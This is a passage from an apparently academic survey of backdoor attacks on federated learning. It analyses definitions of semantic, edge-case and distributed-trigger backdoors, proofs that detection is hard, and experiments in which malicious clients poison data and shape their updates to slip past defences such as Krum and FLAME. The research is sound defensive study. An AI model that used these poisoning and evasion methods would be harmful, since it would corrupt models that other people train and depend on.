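Kerkouche and colleagues write the condition on inputs as $x \notin D$, where $D$ is the combined training data. Any new photograph of a dog literally satisfies this condition, just as any new green car satisfied the third condition of Definition 5. The frog example makes sense only if the condition refers to a kind of picture and not to individual files.

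Of the two rules, the one about inputs has more evidence that it matters. Kerkouche and colleagues tested an in-backdoor with ten clients that all took part in every round. The malicious clients relabelled 5s as 7s and boosted their updates. Under ordinary averaging, accuracy on 5s rose and fell because each boosted update lowered it and the honest clients, whose 5s were correctly labelled, restored it in the next round. This attack is label flipping in Möllering's terms, so the result is weak evidence about rare triggers, but Sun and colleagues suggested the same mechanism for a narrower backdoor.

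### Triggers as ordinary features

The distinctions between semantic and trojan backdoors, between actual and modified images, and between inputs that honest clients do and do not have all depend on some idea of what is natural. Khaddaj and colleagues argue from four premises that this idea cannot be derived from data alone. They describe a trigger by a function $\tau$ that changes both the input and its label, combining the roles of $\mu$ and $\nu$.

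1. A feature is any function $\phi$ that gives each input the value 1 or 0, such as whether a picture contains cat ears. A trigger defines a feature too, with the value 1 for inputs that $\tau$ has produced. It is the same kind of object as $Bd$.
2. An attacker can choose a feature that already occurs in the data, such as the hats pasted onto cats.
3. Some features behave like triggers although nobody planted them, as a tennis ball does in ImageNet.
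4. Nobody has a formal description of how natural images are distributed, so a defender cannot calculate which features ought to be there.

Therefore, a defender with only the dataset cannot decide in general whether a feature came from an attacker. Classical methods for removing bad data do better because they assume the data has a known structure, such as measurements that follow a bell curve. Without a comparable assumption about images, a search for triggers will also find features that no attacker added, such as hats and backgrounds.

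The first premise is so broad that any arbitrary list of pictures counts as a feature. Khaddaj and colleagues note that the definition should ideally allow only some functions, and that their results would still hold under this restriction with small changes. The hat and tennis ball examples show that some triggers resemble natural features, but they do not establish this for a bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark.

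### A proof about detection without assumptions

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that backdoor detection requires assumptions. In their model, clean training samples come from one probability distribution. An attacker replaces some of them with samples from another, and a detector must decide whether this has happened. The detector is given the whole training set and the exact clean distribution, which is far more information than a federated server has. It is not given the attacker's distribution, and it must work for every permitted pair of distributions.

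If there are infinitely many possible samples and the two distributions may overlap even slightly, every detector faces some pair for which it does no better than a coin toss. If the number of possible samples is finite, call it $|\mathcal{Z}|$. For large $|\mathcal{Z}|$, the training set must contain at least roughly

$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{Z}|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

samples, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate and $\beta$ the permitted overlap. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and an overlap of only 0.001, pictures of the size used in CIFAR-10 would require at least $10^{3697}$ training samples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

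A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean samples are equally likely to be any of $10^{12}$ pictures, and the attacker draws from a secret subset of $10^9$ of them. Every poisoned picture could also have been a clean one, so the only clue is that the attacker's pictures start to repeat sooner. Repeats become likely only after tens of thousands of draws, about the square root of $10^9$.

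If the clean and poisoned distributions do not overlap, the obstacle to detection disappears, because a detector that knows the clean distribution can look for samples that distribution could never produce. With 1% poison, a training set of 500 samples contains at least one poisoned sample more than 99% of the time. This seems to support dividing backdoors into semantic and pixel-pattern types, since a stamped digit lies outside $\mathcal{X}$ and a green car lies inside it.

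But a training sample in this theorem includes its label. A green car labelled "bird" never occurs in correctly labelled data, even though green cars do, so the attacker's samples do not overlap with the clean ones. A cat in a hat labelled "cat" could occur. This detector depends on whether the combination of input and label is natural, a criterion that appears in neither Möllering's definitions nor the two-task definition.

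The theorem is about the worst case, including clean distributions that look nothing like real photographs. Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors can still work in particular settings, and conclude that a detector must assume something about the data or the attack, as Khaddaj and colleagues do.

### Strength in place of naturalness

The assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues propose is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ other examples with that feature were in the training set. They use the margin as the output, a measure of how clearly the model prefers an example's given label. The strength of the feature is then

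$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k),$$

the effect of one more example. If the average margin rises from 2.0 to 2.3 when the number of examples with a red square goes from 50 to 51, the strength at $k = 50$ is 0.3. The assumption compares the trigger only with features that occur in equally many examples, and requires it to be stronger by some fixed amount.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 in eight settings with between 1.5% and 10% poisoned examples, training 100,000 models per setting on random subsets of the data. In seven settings, a randomly chosen poisoned example had a higher estimated strength than a randomly chosen clean one at least 97% of the time. In the remaining setting, with 5% poisoned examples and changed labels, the figure was 60.9%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The models had already learned that trigger so well that further examples made no difference, so its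 measured strength was close to zero. When each model trained on 30% of the data instead of half, the figure rose to 99.3%.

A definition based on strength would not need to specify what counts as natural. But the 5% setting shows that a trigger's strength depends on how much data the model is trained on, so the definition would have to fix that amount. It would also not distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature that works equally well. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this for their defence, arguing that if a natural feature is stronger than the attacker's trigger, it would be the more effective trigger, and a defence has no reason to prioritise the planted one.

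### Backdoors that nobody planted

Other researchers have found that models acquire such features without an attack. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a multi-year programme on hidden backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Reese and colleagues found that models often learn false shortcuts from their training data, such as expecting cows wherever there is grass, and that an attacker could exploit these shortcuts like planted triggers. They call the shortcuts "natural trojans", although their own definition of a trojan, a backdoor that someone has embedded intentionally, excludes them.

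A backdoor can also be partly natural, when the attacker strengthens an association already present in the honest data. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (2024) examines sunglasses as a trigger for recognising one particular person. Some ordinary pictures of that person already showed eyeglasses, which resemble sunglasses. According to the paper, this resemblance helped the trigger become a dominant feature of the class once the attacker added pictures with sunglasses.

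Cases like these show that a definition based on naturalness must either depend only on the model's behaviour or also refer to the attacker. For example, suppose nearly everyone wearing a hat in two identical datasets has the label "cat owner". In one, the photographer happened to meet cat owners on a cold day, and in the other, an attacker selected the pictures. The same training procedure produces the same model from both, so a definition based only on the model's behaviour cannot distinguish the attack from the accident. A definition that refers to the attacker can, but nobody can apply it by examining the model or the data, because the two cases differ only in how the pictures were chosen.

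The condition with $\gamma$ is of the second kind, since it compares the model with a clean one. The clean model has to be trained on the data as they would have been without the attack, so someone must know what those data were. Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves know this, so they can call the hats on cats an attack and the tennis ball a flaw.

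## Edge-case backdoors

An attacker can also choose natural inputs that are so rare that hardly any client has an example. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) calls such inputs edge cases and defines a type of backdoor by their rarity. In one of the paper's attacks, a CIFAR-10 classifier labels photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 has a class for planes, but it contains no pictures of Southwest planes.

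### The definition

Let $P_X$ be the probability distribution of inputs. A set of labelled examples $D_{edge}$ is a $p$-edge-case set if, for some small $p > 0$,

$$P_X(x) \le p \quad \text{for every } (x, y) \in D_{edge}.$$

The label $y$ is the one the attacker wants and can differ between inputs, whereas Möllering's $D_{adv}$ pairs each input with its true label. The definition sets no condition on the labels, so a set of correctly labelled rare pictures also qualifies. The backdoor comes from the attacker's goal of making the global model give every $x$ in the set its label $y$ while staying accurate on the ordinary data $D$.

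Taken literally, the condition barely separates rare pictures from common ones. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 colour values, each with 256 levels, so there are about $10^{7398}$ possible pictures, and even a particular photograph of a red car has a minute probability. If $P_X$ is a probability density instead, its values depend on the units, so no value of $p$ is small in itself. The smallest fix is to make the condition relative, for example by counting an input as an edge case if its density is lower than that of 99.9% of ordinary inputs.

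Wang and colleagues exclude $p = 0$ because inputs that never occur are easier to detect than rare ones. But the condition $P_X(x) \le p$ sets only an upper limit, so inputs that never occur still satisfy it for every $p$. Changing the condition to $0 < P_X(x) \le p$ would exclude them.

*On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) studies the inputs that Wang and colleagues wanted to leave out. The attacker makes a CIFAR-10 classifier give one target label to handwritten digits, which belong to none of its ten classes. Xu, Zhang and Hu consider edge cases less reliable for an attacker than such inputs, since a model that generalises well may still label a rare plane correctly. Digits have no correct label in this task, so Definitions 4 and 5, which require the target label to be wrong, do not clearly apply.

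FLAME and MultiKrum identified most of the malicious updates in the simple form of this attack. When the attacker first trained an honest version of each local model and kept the malicious version close to it, backdoor accuracy rose to nearly 100% against both defences. A federated server receives only model updates, so it cannot check for impossible inputs, even if a person who saw them might recognise them easily.

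### Estimating the probability

The attacker does not know $P_X$ and has to estimate it. Wang and colleagues run ordinary examples through a trained classifier and record the values in its penultimate layer, which form an internal summary $\phi(x)$ of each picture. They then fit a Gaussian mixture to these summaries, with one bell-shaped cluster for each of the $C$ classes. The estimated density is

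$$\hat{p}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{C} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(\phi(x);\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k),$$

where cluster $k$ has weight $\pi_k$, centre $\mu_k$ and spread $\Sigma_k$. A picture whose summary lies far from every centre gets a low density.

Wang and colleagues tried this with a classifier trained on MNIST. Digits from ARDIS, a collection taken from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records, had much lower densities than MNIST's own test digits, so they conclude that ARDIS can serve as an edge-case set.

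The result depends heavily on the fitted clusters. Suppose the summary is a single number and an input lies 4 units from the nearest centre. The density at the input is about 1/3,000 of the density at the centre if the cluster's standard deviation is 1, and about 1/7 if it is 2.

The estimate also measures rarity in the classifier's representation, which may differ from rarity in the world. If the network ignores an airline's colours, it represents a Southwest plane like any other plane, and the estimate rates it as common. The estimate also depends on the ordinary examples used to fit the mixture. With non-IID data, an attacker who fits the mixture to one client's pictures learns what is rare for that client, and ARDIS digits would be common for a client that digitises Swedish church records.

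Wang and colleagues assembled their edge-case sets by hand and justified the name by noting that the original datasets contain no such pictures. Absence from a dataset is weaker evidence that a picture is an edge case than a low density would be. A kind of picture that makes up one in 60,000 of all pictures has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 60,000, and many unremarkable kinds of picture are just as likely to be absent.

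### Edge cases among the other types

Edge-case backdoors, like semantic ones, don't require anyone to modify the input. But a semantic trigger is a feature, such as green paint, while an edge-case set is defined only by rarity, and its inputs need not share a feature. Many backdoors fit both descriptions. Green cars make up one in 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, and whether that is rare enough to count as an edge case depends on $p$.

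Because edge-case inputs are rare, they may also be missing from every client's data, which causes a problem for Möllering's definitions. Suppose $D_{adv}$ contains the 49 Southwest photographs that Wang and colleagues held back for testing, each with the true label "airplane", and a model labels nearly all of them "truck" but is otherwise as accurate as the clean model. None of the photographs is in CIFAR-10, so $D_{adv} \cap (D_{train} \cup D_{test}) = \emptyset$ and the backdoor counts as a trojan backdoor, although nobody added anything to the photographs. The finite datasets caused the same problem for a new photograph of a green car, but here it affects the attacker's whole set. If the definitions refer to the distribution instead, the backdoor is semantic, because Southwest planes exist without an attacker.

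### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Wang and colleagues also prove three results about whether backdoors exist and how hard they are to find. Theorem 1 links backdoors to adversarial examples in a fully connected network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and weight matrices of norm at most 1.

Consider one layer with weights $W$, and let $z(x)$ be the values that enter it for input $x$. The matrix $Z$ has one row $z(x)$ for each example in $D \cup D_{edge}$, and $\rho$ is its smallest singular value, which is close to zero if some row is almost a combination of the others. Suppose that a change of length less than $\varepsilon$ to each edge-case input would make the network give the attacker's label. If $ZZ^\top$ is invertible, there are weights $W'$ that produce those labels on the unchanged inputs, with

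$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon \sqrt{|D_{edge}|}}{\rho}.$$

The proof changes only this layer. The new weights must give the old output for every ordinary example and, for every edge case, the output that the old weights would have given for its adversarial version. Since the later layers are unchanged, the network's final output for each edge case is then the same as the original network's output for the adversarial version.

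For example, let $W = (0.8, -0.1)$ and let a positive output mean "truck". An ordinary truck has $z = (1, 0)$ and output 0.8, while a Southwest plane has $z = (0, 1)$ and output −0.1. Altering the plane's picture so that $z = (0.2, 1)$ raises the output to 0.06, so the model labels it "truck". The attacker can get the same output from the unaltered picture by changing the second weight from −0.1 to 0.06, which leaves the ordinary truck's output at 0.8.

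The paper also gives a lower bound, which favours rare inputs. If $e(x)$ is the change that the adversarial alteration makes to $z(x)$, the new weights satisfy

$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \ge \frac{\lVert W e(x) \rVert}{\lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert}$$

for every edge case $x$ and ordinary example $x'$. In the example, the weight changed by 0.16. If the plane had $z = (1, 0.1)$, much closer to the ordinary truck, the same shift in output would require a change of 1.6.

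Wang and colleagues infer that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. The theorem supports this only if $ZZ^\top$ is invertible, which requires the layer to have at least as many inputs as there are examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the layer would need at least 50,000 inputs, but the final layer of the network they used has 512.

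Under that assumption, a backdoor can exist without adversarial examples, because the same equations could give a Southwest plane the same output as any ordinary truck. The adversarial examples only guarantee that a small change in the weights is enough. The theorem doesn't show that local training would find these weights, that they would survive averaging, or that the model would mislabel a Southwest plane outside the attacker's list.

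### The hardness of detecting a backdoor

Wang and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that, for a defender who has the trained network $f$ and the correct labelling function $g$, it is NP-hard to decide whether the two differ anywhere on $[0,1]^n$. A method that did this efficiently in every case would also give efficient solutions to many problems for which none is known.

One of these problems is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of $m$ conditions, each of the form "this or that or the other". The proof builds a network that computes a score $f_i$ between 0 and 1 for each condition and outputs

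$$f(x) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x) - m + 1\Big).$$

With three conditions, the output is 1 if all are satisfied and 0 if only two are. If $g$ is zero everywhere, finding an input where $f$ and $g$ differ is the same as solving the 3-SAT problem.

This is a worst-case result about specially built networks, so checking a typical trained model could be much easier. Its definition of a backdoor also includes any difference between $f$ and $g$, even ordinary errors. A defender who wants to catch most attacks does not have to prove a model correct on every input, and can also examine the updates.

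Proposition 2 is about defenders who search for a backdoor by following gradients, repeatedly altering an input in the direction that changes the output most. If inputs are spread uniformly over $[0,1]^n$, one can construct $f$ and $g$ that are both zero, with zero gradients, outside a tiny region, so a search that starts outside that region has no gradient to follow.

The preprint's proof defines its region as the inputs whose average value is at least 1/2, and mistakenly bounds the region's probability by $e^{-n/2}$. By symmetry, the probability is exactly 1/2. Raising the threshold to 3/4 fixes the proof, since the probability is then at most $e^{-n/8}$, or about $10^{-167}$ for images with $n = 3{,}072$ values.

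Even with this repair, the proposition covers only searches that start at random points. An all-white picture lies inside the region, so a defender who tried one would find the difference at once. Real photographs are also far from uniformly distributed, and a defender can start from pictures of rare but plausible things.

### The experiments of 2020

Wang and colleagues tested edge-case attacks on five tasks.

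| Main task | Clients | Edge cases | Attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 200 | Southwest planes | "truck" |
| EMNIST digits | 3,383 | Sevens from ARDIS | "1" |
| ImageNet pictures | 1,000 | People in traditional Cretan costume | A randomly chosen class |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" |
| Next word on Reddit | 80,000 | Sentences about Athens | An unflattering word, as in "Athens is not safe" |

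The CIFAR-10 test used 245 downloaded photographs of Southwest planes, 196 for training and 49 for testing. Rotated copies increased these to 784 training and 196 test photographs. The Athens test was weaker because it used the same sentences for training and testing, so it could not distinguish a general response from memorisation.

The simplest attack was data poisoning, in which the malicious client trained as usual on a mixture of ordinary and edge-case examples. In a second attack, the client also pulled its model back whenever it moved further than a distance $\delta$ from the global model, so that the update would pass the server's limit on length. A third attack scaled up the update as well. On CIFAR-10, where the server's limit was 2, the attacker used $\delta = 2$ without scaling and $\delta = 0.1$ with it.

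Data poisoning succeeded in Wang and colleagues' experiments, after failing in those of Bagdasaryan and colleagues and of Bhagoji and colleagues. Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to too few backdoor examples in the malicious client's data. Their own attacks worked well when edge cases made up more than half of that data. In their experiments, a malicious client usually took part once every ten rounds. Their server also applied the full average of the updates, whereas the server in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment applied a tenth of it.

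They report that controlling 0.5% to 1% of clients is enough for the attack to succeed. On CIFAR-10, 0.5% is a single client, which the server would select in one round out of 20. When attackers participated less often, the attack took longer but still succeeded if training ran long enough. Narrow networks were harder to backdoor than wide ones, but they also did worse on the main task.

Wang and colleagues also tested the attack when some honest clients had correctly labelled edge cases. They gave half of the edge-case examples to about 2% of the honest clients, or 90% of the examples to about 5%. The attack became less effective as the honest clients had more of the examples, as one would expect from Sun and colleagues' explanation of their own results. It was still relatively strong when the honest clients had half.

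On CIFAR-10, an even split would give honest clients about 390 pictures of Southwest planes, or 0.8% of all the training data. That is about 15 times the share of green cars. The inputs on which the backdoor survived were therefore no longer especially rare in training, although only a few clients had them.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In Dao and colleagues' repeated attacks, the edge-case attack was about twice as effective on handwritten characters as on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging. They conclude that the edge-case attack's success depends on the dataset, but that it generally lasts longer than a fixed pixel pattern. The table compares the two attacks. Each cell gives the highest backdoor accuracy in per cent, then the number of rounds it stayed above 50% after the attack stopped. RFA combines updates by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to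 all of them.

| Aggregation | CIFAR-10, edge-case | CIFAR-10, fixed pattern | Handwriting, edge-case | Handwriting, fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 50.5 / 0 | 70.5 / 263 | 94.0 / 198 | 67.9 / 48 |
| Norm clipping | 51.5 / 0 | 59.4 / 127 | 94.0 / 184 | 69.1 / 51 |
| Median | 99.5 / 26 | 90.9 / 6 | 93.0 / 50 | 28.5 / 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 79.6 / 15 | 94.6 / 20 | 96.0 / 36 | 88.3 / 49 |
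| RFA | 78.6 / 39 | 95.9 / 70 | 97.0 / 139 | 99.8 / 156 |
| Krum | 48.5 / 0 | 20.2 / 0 | 99.0 / 132 | 0.3 / 0 |

The edge-case backdoor lasted longer in five of the 12 comparisons and the fixed pattern in six, so these figures do not support the general claim. However, the 50% threshold puts the edge-case attack at a disadvantage on CIFAR-10. Under plain averaging, the attack peaked at 50.5%, so even a slow decline would give a lifespan of zero.

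Krum's results differ most between the two triggers. On handwriting, it stopped the fixed pattern completely but did not stop the edge-case backdoor. In 2020, Wang and colleagues had found that edge-case data poisoning failed against Krum and that, to get past it, the attacker had to keep the update close to the global model.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested smaller shares of malicious clients, from 1% to 10%. The server selected ten of 100 clients at random, and the clients differed in their data, computing power and connections. Most attacks were less reliable under these conditions than in idealised tests. On Texas100, a set of hospital records that the model classifies by medical procedure into 100 classes, the edge-case attack remained effective at every share tested. Model replacement, Neurotoxin and the distributed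 attack did much worse.

This comparison is hard to interpret. Model replacement depends on scaling the attacker's update, but Chen and colleagues argue that realistic attackers should not scale their updates, and they do not state what scaling factor they used. They also do not report the triggers or target labels, so it is unclear which hospital records counted as edge cases. If a clean model often misclassifies those records, some of the measured success would be ordinary error.

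### Honest clients with unusual data

A server that rejects unusual updates may also reject honest clients whose data are unusual. Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by dividing the Southwest pictures among the attacker and ten honest clients. Krum never selected an update from any of these 11 clients. MultiKrum accepted some, but only when several of the honest clients with these pictures were in the same round.

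They also measured the effect on accuracy. If $p_i$ is the model's accuracy on client $i$'s data, their accuracy parity ratio is

$$\frac{\min_i p_i}{\max_i p_i}.$$

A model with 90% accuracy for one client and 45% for another has a ratio of at most 0.5. In the experiment, 91 honest clients took part in every round, and one of them had 588 extra pictures of planes from another airline, WOW, correctly labelled "airplane". The Krum defence rejected both this client and the attacker. This kept backdoor accuracy low, but the model could not recognise the WOW planes, so the ratio was low too. Without a defence, the ratio was higher, but the model learned the backdoor.

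Krum is an extreme case because it keeps one update per round and discards the rest, whether or not they are unusual. Norm clipping excludes no clients, but it did not stop edge-case data poisoning. Adding noise to the global model weakened the backdoor, but it lowered accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes more than on the main task.

The difficulty follows from the definition of an edge case, because the attacker and an honest client may have the same rare pictures and differ only in the labels, which the server cannot see. More recent defences also reject many honest clients. Dao and colleagues tested two of them on the handwriting task, where each client is a real writer, in rounds without any malicious client. FLAME had a false-positive rate of 39.3%, and DeepSight, which inspects the submitted models for signs of a backdoor, had a rate of 25.6%. These rates do not show whether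 the rejected writers were the ones with unusual handwriting.

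## Backdoors divided among several clients

In most attacks, malicious clients train on the same trigger that later activates the backdoor. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distributed backdoor attack, which splits the trigger into pieces and gives each malicious client one piece to train on. When the model is in use, the attacker adds the complete trigger to an input, although no client trained on the complete trigger.

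On CIFAR-10, the trigger consisted of four white bars in a two-by-two grid in the top left corner, each one pixel high and six pixels wide. Each of four malicious clients drew one bar on some of its pictures and labelled them "bird". If $R(x, \phi_i)$ is the picture $x$ with piece $i$ added, client $i$ tries to maximise

$$\sum_{x \in \text{poisoned}} \Pr[G^{t+1}(R(x, \phi_i)) = y_t] \;+ \sum_{(x,y) \in \text{clean}} \Pr[G^{t+1}(x) = y].$$

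This objective does not include the complete trigger. Each client trains the model to classify images containing its own bar as "bird", and the attacker relies on the server's averaging to combine the four associations.

The pieces of a trigger can be feature values instead of pixels. Xie and colleagues also attacked a model that predicts loan status, with 51 clients that each held one US state's records. Three malicious clients each raised a different two of six unimportant features slightly above their usual maximum, and the complete trigger raised all six.

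### The original evidence

Xie and colleagues claimed that the distributed attack reaches higher backdoor accuracy, lasts longer and evades defences better than an attack by a single client with the complete trigger. They tested it on the loan records and three image datasets. When all the malicious clients took part in every round, the distributed attack had higher backdoor accuracy on all four datasets. In a second test, each malicious client sent one scaled update. On MNIST, the four clients with pieces of the trigger sent theirs in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the single client sent its update in round 18. Fifty rounds later, backdoor accuracy was 89% for the distributed attack and 21% for the single-client attack.

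Xie and colleagues gave both attacks about the same total number of trigger pixels to make the comparison fair. On MNIST, each bar had four pixels, and a malicious client stamped 20 images in every batch of 64. Four clients with one bar each therefore stamped 4 × 20 × 4 = 320 pixels per batch, and one client with all four bars stamped 20 × 16 = 320. But the four clients contributed 80 poisoned images instead of 20, and four malicious updates instead of one.

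An appendix partly corrects for this by letting the single client attack four times, with a quarter as many poisoned pictures each time. The distributed attack then did better on MNIST and the loan data, but the single client did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Xie and colleagues considered this comparison also not entirely fair, because the single client attacked four times while each client with a piece of the trigger attacked only once. When they instead gave the single client a quarter of its data for each update, the distributed attack lasted longer on all three image datasets.

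The evidence on defences has the same problem. On MNIST, FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients that keep sending similar updates, held the single-client attack to 2.9% backdoor accuracy in round 30, while the distributed attack reached 91.6%. However, FoolsGold gave the single client a weight of 1.00 and the four clients in the distributed attack a combined weight of 3.98. Xie and colleagues attribute the distributed attack's success to this larger total.

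Including all four attackers in every round also made the attack look stronger than it would be under random selection. If the server picks ten of 100 clients at random, it picks all four attackers in about one round in 18,700. In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, Fang and Chen (2023) call a fixed number of attackers per round unrealistic. With random selection, the distributed attack failed on Tiny ImageNet even against plain averaging.

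### More pieces and more clients

In the attack by Liu and colleagues, each malicious client trains on a different combination of pieces. With $m$ pieces, the attack needs one client for each of the $2^m - 2$ combinations that are neither empty nor complete. Four pieces require 14 malicious clients, and nine would require 510.

In *SADBA*, Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025) remove this fixed link by spreading the combinations evenly over however many clients the attacker controls. They report that this lowers the minimum number of malicious clients by up to 98.2% for nine pieces, from 510 to nine. Their attack also chooses the trigger's position separately for each picture and adjusts how long each malicious client trains.

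Other researchers attacked models that classify graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds, with triggers divided into small groups of connected nodes. The baseline in *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) was again one malicious client with the combined trigger. In *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (2024), the complete trigger worked better than any client's own piece, although no client had trained on it. *DBA-DFL* (2025) moved the attack to a network without a central server, where clients exchange models with their neighbours. The attack's success depended on where the attackers were in the network.

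### What the 2019 definitions leave out

Möllering's thesis does not cover distributed backdoors. By Definition 5, a model with the four-bar backdoor has an ordinary trojan backdoor, because pictures with the four bars are not in the original data. The definition describes only the finished model, so it cannot distinguish this backdoor from one that a single client implanted by training on all four bars.

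Definition 1 can measure backdoor accuracy for a single bar if the attacker's set contains only pictures with that bar. But showing that the model needs all four bars requires comparing backdoor accuracy across every combination of bars, and none of the 2019 definitions makes comparisons across triggers.

"Distributed" can refer to training divided among several clients or to a trigger that works only as a whole. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues combines the two, defining a "distributed-trigger backdoor attack" as one in which clients train on separate pieces of the trigger and the attacker uses the combined trigger. A model trained this way can still respond to a single piece.

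### Composition and budget

Lian and colleagues define the two meanings separately. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the complete trigger, as a set of pieces, and let $B(S)$ be the model's backdoor accuracy on inputs that carry only the pieces in $S$. A backdoor has necessary composition (Definition 1 in their paper) if

$$B(\mathcal{T}) \ge \tau \quad \text{and} \quad B(S) \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } S \subsetneq \mathcal{T}.$$

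The attack must succeed with the complete trigger and fail with every smaller combination. The printed definition applies the second condition to all subsets, including $\mathcal{T}$ itself, so no model could meet both conditions when $\epsilon$ is below $\tau$. When Lian and colleagues classify their own models, they apply the second condition only to proper subsets, as this section does. They set $\tau$ to 80% and $\epsilon$ to 20%.

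A piece is independently effective (Definition 2) if it reaches $\tau$ alone. Composition is partial if the complete trigger works, no single piece reaches $\tau$, and at least one incomplete combination exceeds $\epsilon$. The table shows the results of applying these rules to four invented models.

| Complete trigger | Best single piece | Best incomplete combination | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 15% | Necessary composition |
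| 90% | 20% | 70% | Partial composition |
| 90% | 85% | 88% | Independently effective piece |
| 75% | 85% | 85% | Not implanted |

The rules misclassify the model in the last row. A single bar activates its backdoor 85% of the time, but the model counts as having no backdoor because the rules check the complete trigger first. Checking whether any combination reaches $\tau$ would fix this. The class of partial composition is also very broad, since it includes both a model whose best piece reaches 79% and one that barely responds to three bars out of four.

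The attacker's budget (Definition 4) describes the training side. It has four parts:

- the number of malicious updates;
- the number of poisoned examples;
- the weight of the malicious updates in the averaging;
- the number of trigger pixels in the poisoned examples.

Two attacks are update-matched if they agree on the first three and pixel-matched if they agree on the last. A split trigger and a complete trigger cannot agree on all four, because a picture with one bar has only a quarter of the complete trigger's pixels. Attacks that are only pixel-matched can still differ widely in the other quantities. At the poisoning rate Xie and colleagues give for MNIST, their attack stamps 320 pixels per batch, using four clients and 80 poisoned pictures. At the rate Liu and colleagues give, theirs stamps 336 pixels, using 14 clients and 42 poisoned pictures.

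### Separating the attackers from the pieces

Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and found none that compared a split trigger with a complete one used by the same attackers. They also examined 15 papers that used the distributed attack to test a defence or for comparison with a new attack. Four of these did not report how many clients carried out the distributed attack, eight did not report whether those clients were forced into rounds or sampled, and none tested the pieces of the trigger individually.

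Dao and colleagues had come closer to a fair test. Their attacker controlled the same share of clients with either trigger, and the pieces of the distributed trigger together had as many pixels as the fixed pattern. Lian and colleagues note that the distributed attack was weaker in this comparison, but each of its poisoned pictures carried fewer trigger pixels.

To separate the two effects, Lian and colleagues did 875 training runs, using the same clients, data and random client selection for the attacks they compared. The table gives each attack's budget relative to that of four clients with the complete trigger.

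| Attack | Malicious updates | Poisoned pictures | Averaging weight | Trigger pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One client, complete trigger | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Four clients, complete trigger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four clients, one piece each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Four clients, two overlapping pieces each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Four clients, complete trigger on fewer pictures | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |

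Xie and colleagues compared the first and third rows, which match only in pixels. Comparing the first two rows shows the effect of adding attackers, and comparing the second and third shows the effect of splitting the trigger.

The server selected ten of 100 clients per round and averaged their updates. The main setting was the spread-out schedule from Lian and colleagues' durability test, with 200 rounds of random selection followed by 100 honest rounds. Malicious clients did not scale their updates. Every run used pixel patches, image classification and federated averaging, so the results may not carry over to loan records, graphs or text. The main experiment had 510 runs, of which 490 finished. Lian and colleagues designed an additional 365 runs after seeing the main results and label them exploratory.

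The next table gives backdoor accuracy in per cent without a defence, first when the attack stopped and then 100 honest rounds later.

| Data and network | One client, complete trigger | Four clients, complete trigger | Four clients, one piece each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 86.7 / 81.6 | 99.3 / 97.5 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 41.5 / 18.4 | 92.0 / 67.3 | 36.0 / 29.0 |
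| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 63.9 / 62.3 | 97.8 / 96.1 | 99.4 / 98.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 29.9 / 19.0 | 94.4 / 79.3 | 40.6 / 25.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5 / 17.2 | 87.0 / 53.2 | 86.4 / 43.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3 / 23.7 | 81.1 / 60.8 | 75.4 / 44.3 |

With ResNet-18, Xie and colleagues' comparison would give the distributed attack a lead of 34.9 percentage points at the stop. The middle column shows that this lead comes from the three additional attackers, who add 35.5 points, while splitting the trigger reduces it by 0.6.

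Adding attackers raised backdoor accuracy in every repetition of all 30 comparisons. The average gain per comparison ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 points, with the largest gains in exploratory runs with 14 attackers. Each comparison had only five repetitions, and all five would change in the same direction 6% of the time if adding attackers had no effect. Agreement across 30 comparisons is much stronger evidence, although the comparisons are not independent because they share some runs.

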